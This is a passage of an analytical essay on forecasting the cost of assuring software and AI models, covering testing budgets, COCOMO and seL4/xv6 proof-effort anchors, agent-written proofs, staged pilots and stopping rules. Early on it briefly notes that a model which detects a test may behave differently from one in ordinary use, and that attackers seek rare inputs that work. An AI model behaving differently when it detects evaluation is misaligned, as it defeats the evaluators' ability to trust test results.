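| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,500 | $300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $15 million | $3 million |

Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower costs ten times as much. A single failure during testing raises the number of tests needed to support the same claim by more than half. Even the failure rate in the last row may be too high for a popular product, since a service with 100 million daily conversations could still have up to ten failures a day.

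The formula also assumes that tests are a random sample of use. But attackers look for the rare input that works, and a model that detects a test may behave differently from one in ordinary use. Developers therefore pay specialists to attack the model. There is no formula for how many hours of failed attacks are enough, and a skilled team may find in a day what a weaker one misses in a month.

AI agents can run and grade tests cheaply, but the savings are harder to trust than they are for proofs. Donaldson quotes ARIA's view that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". That holds for proofs because a small checker rejects invalid ones, but there is no such checker when one model grades another's answers. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that evidence produced with AI's help must still be open to independent inspection. A budget for automated testing therefore needs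 money for people to check samples of the grader's work. Stricter claims need more of this checking, because a single missed failure in a hundred thousand tests can invalidate the result.

Common Criteria evaluations are a rough comparison for outside audits of AI models. Such an audit probably also has a large fixed cost for agreeing the scope, arranging access and preparing documents. The schedule would be a bigger problem, because an EAL4 evaluation took one to two years and developers may release a new model before an audit that long is finished.

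A model will also probably need to be assured more than once. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Suppose a first assessment costs $1 million, the developer releases four new versions a year, and reassessing each one costs 40% as much as the first. Over three years the total is $5.8 million, and the first assessment is only about a sixth of it. The 40% is invented, but the cost of reassessment is the number to look for in any quotation. Skipping a test is much harder to justify for a retrained model than for a verified program, because retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, whereas engineers can often see which proofs a change to a program affects.

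Overruns may be a misleading measure of how well people forecast these costs. Unless a standard specifies the required evidence in advance, a team short of money can run fewer tests, narrow its claims and finish on budget. Useful records would list the claims that the evidence supported alongside the cost, so that later forecasters could tell whether a low cost reflected a less thorough assessment.

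## What the cases share, where they differ, and a worked forecast

The table compares forecasts from the different kinds of project. Nobody published a forecast for xv6, so its row uses one calculated from seL4's rates.

| Case | Forecast | When made | Outcome | Error | Evidence on scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO on 15 business systems | Formula, with true sizes entered | After completion | About 220 person-months on average | Mean relative error about 600%, mostly too high | Exponents of 1.05 to 1.20 assumed |
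| COCOMO II on US military projects | Formula, refitted | After completion | Usually more effort than estimated | Mean relative error 33% in the best group | Exponents fitted elsewhere run from 0.66 to 1.49 |
| IT projects, 2002–2014 | Budgets | At approval | Median on budget, mean 1.8 times budget | Mean overrun 80% | Similar tail for small and large budgets |
| Flight-control system, level A | 1,257 person-months | 2013, at the start | 1,780 person-months | 29% too low | One project |
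| Repeat of seL4 | 8 person-years | Soon after the first proof | No comparable repeat | Unknown | Proof size rises with the square of statement size |
| Flyspeck | 20 person-years | 2003 | About 20, in 2014 | Close to zero | One project |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | No path to a full proof by 2029 | April 2026 | Full proof in August 2026 | At least three years too late | Page counts did better than the expert |
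| xv6 | 18 person-years, from seL4's rates | After completion | About 0.56 person-years | Over 30 times too high | One project |
| 43 small repositories | None | – | Best agent finished 27, at $106 each | – | Kind of specification mattered more than number |

### What carries over and what does not

The overall level of an estimate transfers poorly to new settings. COCOMO's estimates were about six times too high for Kemerer's business systems, and seL4's rates were thirty times too high for xv6. COCOMO had no term for the difference between defence software and COBOL, just as a cost per line of seL4 doesn't account for who writes the proof.

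The problem remains when agents write both proofs in the same year. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a library for which AI agents translated 24 research papers in economics and computation into Lean, 20 of them completely. The library has 986,391 lines, and at list prices its tokens would have cost about $16,400, or 1.7 cents per line. At Opus 5's prices, which are very similar, the xv6 tokens would have cost 8.2 cents per line of agent-written proof, about five times as much.

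Errors are also lopsided. Both the IT projects and the best agent's runs on the 43 repositories had a mean well above the median.

The third recurring problem is confusion about what a figure includes. Published totals for seL4 run from 8 to 25 person-years, and the xv6 bill is under $3,000 in subscriptions or about $49,000 at metered prices. *SpecAgent* (2026), which tests agents that write specifications for C programs, compares an average of 28 minutes per program with the five calendar months people needed to specify and verify a parser for X.509 certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. But a figure in calendar months leaves out how many people worked on the parser, and the average test program may be a much smaller job.

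The scale exponent does not carry over. Studies of ordinary software disagree on whether it is above or below 1, the seL4 proofs suggest something near 2, and a rough comparison of xv6 with the 43 repositories gave about 1.3.

The price of labour varies too. The sources on seL4 imply that a person-year cost between $138,000 and $254,000. Token prices also vary. Anthropic halves the price of Opus 5.5 for batch jobs that can wait and doubles it for fast mode, so the same tokens can differ fourfold in price before any negotiated discount. The tokens for *EconCSLib* came with a $200-a-month subscription that its author received free.

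### Six forecasts for one component

Suppose AI agents have written a 50,000-line component and its owner wants a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. The simplest forecast takes one finished project as an anchor and scales it:

effort = anchor's effort × (50,000 ÷ anchor's size)^b

Trustworthy Systems estimates that seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 25 person-years, including design and research. A 50,000-line system would be 5.75 times that size (50,000 ÷ 8,700). The 6,657 lines of xv6 took 0.56 person-years if Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked full time, and a 50,000-line system would be 7.51 times that size.

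| Exponent *b* | seL4: ratio to the power *b* | seL4: person-years | xv6: ratio to the power *b* | xv6: person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 144 | 7.51 | 4.2 |
| 1.10 | 6.85 | 171 | 9.19 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 826 | 56.4 | 32 |

The exponent of 1.10 is COCOMO II's nominal value. The exponent of 2 comes from Matichuk and colleagues, who found that proof size grows with the square of statement size. Using it here assumes that statement size grows in proportion to code size.

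The highest forecast is about 200 times the lowest. The choice of anchor accounts for a factor of about 34 and the choice of exponent for about six. By comparison, COCOMO II's estimates were within 30% of the actual effort on three-quarters of the projects used to calibrate it. Leaving seL4's design and coding out of the 25 person-years would lower the forecasts in its column by less than a fifth, which is small compared with the 200-fold range.

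Averaging the six would be a mistake, because their geometric mean of about 49 person-years is far too low if people write the proof by hand and probably far too high if agents write it. The owner knows whether people or agents will write the proof, so they should use xv6 instead.

xv6 also gives a little evidence about the exponent. Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept a separate specification, proof and linking file for each kernel function, so that no function's proof depended on another's. About 35% of the lines that agents wrote are proofs of individual functions, which should grow roughly in proportion to the code. About 12% define the kernel's shared abstractions and invariants, which could grow faster. Lines of agent-written proof are a poor measure of effort, so this is only a hint, but it favours an exponent a little above 1 for a component with clear internal boundaries. An exponent of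 2 is worth keeping as a stress test.

The central forecast is therefore 5.1 person-years. The owner's team will probably know less about this kind of proof than the two MIT researchers did, which would raise the figure. The figure would be lower for a component that does not touch hardware, because it would avoid much of what made xv6 difficult.

### What the anchor leaves out

The 5.1 person-years cover the people who direct the agents. They leave out the tokens and the work that Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need to do or have not yet had to do.

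**Tokens.** The recorded xv6 tokens would cost $49,100 at Opus 5.5 prices. Adjusting for the roughly 9% of sessions that are missing raises this to about $54,000, and multiplying by 9.19 gives about $500,000. Output made up only 13% of the *EconCSLib* bill and a similar share for xv6, so the forecast has to include the cost of the text that agents read.

**Specification.** The seL4 team had to decide what its kernel should do, whereas developers already knew roughly what a Unix kernel should do. The team spent 0.5 person-years on formal specifications. Scaled by code size, that is 2.9 person-years, or 34 person-months, for the new component. The forecast adds half of this, 17 person-months, because the xv6 figure already includes some specification work.

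Having agents write the specification also costs money, because they use more tokens. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on real software issues that they had to resolve with machine-checked proofs. The agent read about 389,000 tokens per solved task when it received a specification and 517,000 when it had to write one. Once the specification existed, asking for a proof as well as a fix added less than 6% to the tokens.

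Independent reviewers have to read the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. For xv6, these run to 4,627 lines, of which 1,591 describe the permitted behaviour. If the lines describing behaviour grow with the code and the rest stay fixed, the component would need about 15,000 lines of definitions. At an assumed 25 lines an hour, each reader would take 600 hours, so two readers would take about 8 person-months in total.

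At $15,000 per person-month, the rate used for the certified systems, the first verified version comes to:

| Item | Person-months | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the proof | 62 | $0.92 million |
| Tokens | – | $0.50 million |
| Specification | 17 | $0.26 million |
| Independent review | 8 | $0.12 million |
| Total | 87 | $1.80 million |

The scaled person-years are only half of this. Several inputs, including the reading rate, are guesses, but leaving the items out would amount to guessing that they are zero.

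### From a median to a budget

The $1.80 million is best read as a median, because it includes no allowance for the project going badly. Converting it to a mean or an 80th percentile requires a measure of spread, which here is the σ of a lognormal distribution.

The records suggest a σ between about 0.5 and 1. *Specula* (2026) describes agents that write formal models of software systems and search them automatically for bugs. Across 48 systems, the median token cost was $57, with a range of $19 to $168. Both extremes are about a factor of three from the median, which for 48 draws from a lognormal implies a σ of about 0.5. This low value is for one automated procedure. Little's software schedules implied about 0.6, and the gap between mean and median on the 43 repositories implies 0.7 to 1.0. For a first project of its kind, 1 seems more prudent.

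| Spread | Median | Mean | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.6 | $1.8 million | $2.2 million | $3.0 million |
| σ = 1 | $1.8 million | $3.0 million | $4.2 million |

The owner of this one component might budget $4.2 million, while a funder of many such components should expect to pay an average of $3.0 million each, plus the cost of those that never finish. If one project in four stops after spending half its expected cost, the cost per finished component rises by a sixth, to $3.5 million. The one-in-four figure is invented. The best agent failed to finish 37% of the repositories, but it had a 90-minute limit that a real project would not have.

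Maintenance adds to the cost of the original proof. The 25 xv6 kernel updates with timings took 157 of the project's 6,058 prompts, or about 3%. Those repairs were mostly mechanical, although the typical update changed about 2,800 lines of written specifications and proofs. A change that breaks the invariants takes more work, and one such change to seL4 took between 9% and 17% of the original proof effort. If each year brings 25 routine updates and one disruptive change, annual maintenance would cost roughly 15% of the original spending on directing the proof and on tokens. Over five years, at σ = 1, that adds about $1.8 million.

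The funder's average is then about $5.2 million per component, nearly six times the $0.92 million that scaling xv6's person-years gives. Scaling seL4 at the same exponent would give $31 million for people's time alone. With σ = 1, the middle 80% of outcomes span a factor of 13, which is too narrow to cover the difference between the xv6 and seL4 figures. The six forecasts span a factor of 200.

### Do old projects say anything about new ones?

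A sceptic could object that a record of past projects is useless when the technology changes this fast. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compares Buzzard's grant with the agents' 11 days, and a forecast range fitted to earlier formalisations would not have covered that gap. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make proofs vastly cheaper, and the xv6 proof confirmed this within a year.

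The objection is right about the cost of work that agents have taken over. A budget based on seL4's person-years per line would be badly wrong for the new component. But records of people's work are still the best guide to the cost of specification and review. If better agents cut both the cost of directing the proof and the token bill by a factor of ten, the total for the first version would drop from $1.80 million to about $0.52 million, and specification and review would rise from a fifth of the total to almost three-quarters.

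The spread may also stay stable for longer than the level. The spread for agents, 0.5 to 1.0, is close to that for human projects, although the records measure different things. Agents also produce new records quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* quotes Buzzard's view that such proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon", so each finished job may lower the cost of the next.

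### Two points and a curve

Another objection is that two anchors cannot fix a curve, and the arithmetic bears this out in a rather silly way. A line drawn through seL4 and xv6 has an exponent of:

ln(25 ÷ 0.56) ÷ ln(8,700 ÷ 6,657) = 14

At that exponent, the 50,000-line component would take more than a trillion person-years. The two kernels are nearly the same size, so almost all of the difference in effort between them comes from 17 years of better methods, the agents and the scope of the proofs. The pair therefore gives no usable estimate of how effort grows with size.

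This objection is correct, and changing the formula would not resolve it. More anchors would help only if they came from projects that used similar agents on components of very different sizes, and few such projects have published their hours. But the owner can get the missing data points by verifying part of the component first.

### Forecasting in stages

In a staged forecast, the owner pays for a small part of the proof, measures its cost, refits the formula, and then decides whether to continue.

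Scaling from xv6 gives 4 to 5 person-months for a 5,000-line slice, whichever of the three exponents is right, while scaling from seL4 gives 8 to 14 person-years. Building one slice would therefore show which anchor is closer, for less than a tenth of the effort in the central forecast. It would give almost no information about the exponent, because the slice is about as large as the anchors. If the slice takes 6 person-months, the whole component will take 60 person-months at an exponent of 1, 76 at 1.10 and 600 at 2.

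A second stage tests the exponent. Suppose the team extends the proof to 15,000 lines, including the connections to the first slice, and the total so far is 20 person-months:

exponent = ln(20 ÷ 6) ÷ ln(15,000 ÷ 5,000) = 1.10

forecast = 20 × (50,000 ÷ 15,000)^1.10 = 75 person-months, of which 55 remain

If the second stage had brought the total to 54 person-months, the exponent would be 2 and the forecast 600.

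Measurements from two slices are noisy. If the total were 25 person-months instead of 20, the exponent would be 1.30 and the forecast about 120, so a 25% increase in one measurement raises the forecast by 60%. The team may also get faster as it learns, or switch to a better model halfway through, and either would make the exponent look too low. A third stage at 30,000 lines would leave much less to extrapolate.

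The choice of slice matters more than the refitting. *Specula* found that token cost followed a system's complexity more closely than its size, and that a few complex modules cost far more than the rest. A pilot on the easiest module would therefore produce a forecast that is much too low. The slice should include at least one property that holds across many functions, since the seL4 team spent most of its design-proof effort on such properties.

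The pilot should also include a change to a specification that the agents have already used, because a pilot with only new proofs would miss the slowest part of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents wrote new specifications and proofs with little supervision, but needed careful prompting to revise existing ones and tended to drift back to the old design.

For each function in the slice, the team should record hours, tokens, restarts, lines of code and lines of specification. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues found in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing* that the length of seL4's specification correlated with the length of its code. If the same holds in the pilot, the owner can write the other specifications early and use their length to forecast the remaining work.

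### When to stop

The owner should write down the stopping rule before the pilot, because it is hard to be objective after spending the money. The basic rule is to compare the remaining cost with the value of a finished proof, ignoring money already spent.

Suppose the proof is worth $2 million to the owner. Tokens add about $8,000 to each person-month in the central forecast, so a person-month costs about $23,000. After the second stage, the remaining 55 person-months cost about $1.3 million, so the owner should continue. If the exponent were 2, the remaining 546 person-months would cost about $12.6 million, and the owner should stop, having spent about $1.2 million. Without the stages, the owner might have discovered this only after spending several times as much.

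Progress reports can hide the fact that a project has stalled. On one repository for checking certificates, Ye and colleagues found that the best run proved 112 of 119 specifications, or 94%, but every run by every agent failed the same seven. The best agent left 16 repositories unfinished, and only six of them had five or fewer specifications left to prove. It is better to track the time since the agents last proved something difficult, and whether the remaining specifications all depend on the same missing invariant.

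A stalled proof doesn't always mean the project should end. Three of the hardest xv6 problems took three attempts each, so three is a reasonable limit to write into the rule. After a third failed attempt, the owner can narrow the claim, for example to the no-crash property that Anthropic proved for 123 libraries, or verify a smaller core and isolate the rest. Both give a weaker guarantee, and the owner should decide in advance which would still be worth paying for.

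### Why a trained model cannot have a pilot yet

A pilot needs a piece of work that resembles the rest and a way to tell when that piece is finished. For software, the piece is finished when the proof checker accepts the proof. For an AI model, nobody can write "will not deceive its users" as a statement that a checker could verify. A model also has no useful measure of size to enter in the formula.

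Retraining can also change any part of a model's behaviour, so a part that has been assured may need to be assured again. The cost of assuring the first tenth of a model's uses therefore does not show what the other nine-tenths will cost.

Testing is the part that evaluators can already do in stages, because they can count the tests. At the prices assumed earlier, 3,000 random tests cost about $1,800. If a team sees two failures among them, it cannot support a claim of one failure in 100,000, and it need not pay $180,000 for the 300,000 tests that claim would require.
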